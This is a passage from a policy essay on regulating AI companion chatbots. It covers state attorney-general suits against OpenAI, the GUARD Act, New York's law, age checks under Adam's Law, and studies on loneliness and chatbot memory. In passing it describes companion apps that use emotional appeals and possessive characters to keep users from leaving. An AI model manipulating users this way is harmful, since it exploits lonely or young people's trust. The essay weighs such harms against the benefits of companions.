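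Courts may test general consumer law against chatbot design before they test the newer laws. Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026) report in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. The attorneys general allege that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe although its design put children and other vulnerable people in serious danger. The allegations concern a general-purpose assistant, and a court could decide them without ruling on emotional manipulation.

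The federal GUARD Act would ban companions designed to simulate relationships with minors. In June, Tulfo and Liu (2026) reported in *States Step in Where Congress Stalls on AI Safeguards for Kids* that the bill was waiting for a vote in the full Senate.

### The case against strict rules

Strict rules could take away something that helps people. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of research on companions, reports that users often describe feeling less isolated and use chatbots to practise conversations or cope with stress. Average harm also seems low in short trials. De Freitas notes that in the three-week comparison with word games, among 183 participants, using a companion had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or human relationships. A ban on simulated relationships would remove the benefits for everyone to protect a minority, and some users might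 have nobody else to talk to.

Their losses would include personalisation, such as a companion's ability to recall a bereavement like Ruth's without being told again. The four-week trial suggests that this loss would be small for most people, since memory didn't make the chatbot more helpful or likeable. But memory may matter a great deal to a few people, and harm a few others, without this showing in the average.

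Limits on inferences needn't make a chatbot less useful. Many of the inferences that troubled Monteiro's participants were wrong, out of date or useless to them. Letting people correct or remove these inferences could improve both their privacy and the chatbot's answers.

Vague rules can also make companies overcautious. Associated Press' *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026) quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, who asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". A child who writes that nobody likes them needs a kind answer, but a company that fears a fine for flattery or emotional appeals might program its chatbot to respond coldly, or exclude children altogether. Character.ai removed open-ended chat for under-18s in 2025. This protects teenagers from its more possessive characters, but also stops them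 from practising conversations, which had helped one teenager confess to a crush.

Protecting children also affects adults' privacy. Adam's Law requires companies to determine every user's age by approved methods or apply the children's protections to everyone. An adult may therefore have to prove their age to keep their companion's memory. This would give the company more personal information, although the law is partly meant to limit that information.

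These objections are strongest against broad bans on warmth, memory or relationships, and much weaker against a rule that a chatbot must let people leave. A companion that answers "good night" with "good night" can still be kind and remember what its user said. A regulator could check compliance much as De Freitas and colleagues did, by saying goodbye to each app a few hundred times from new accounts, without reading anyone's private conversations. It would need test accounts with long histories, or access to the company's records, to find out how an app treats someone who has confided in it for a year.
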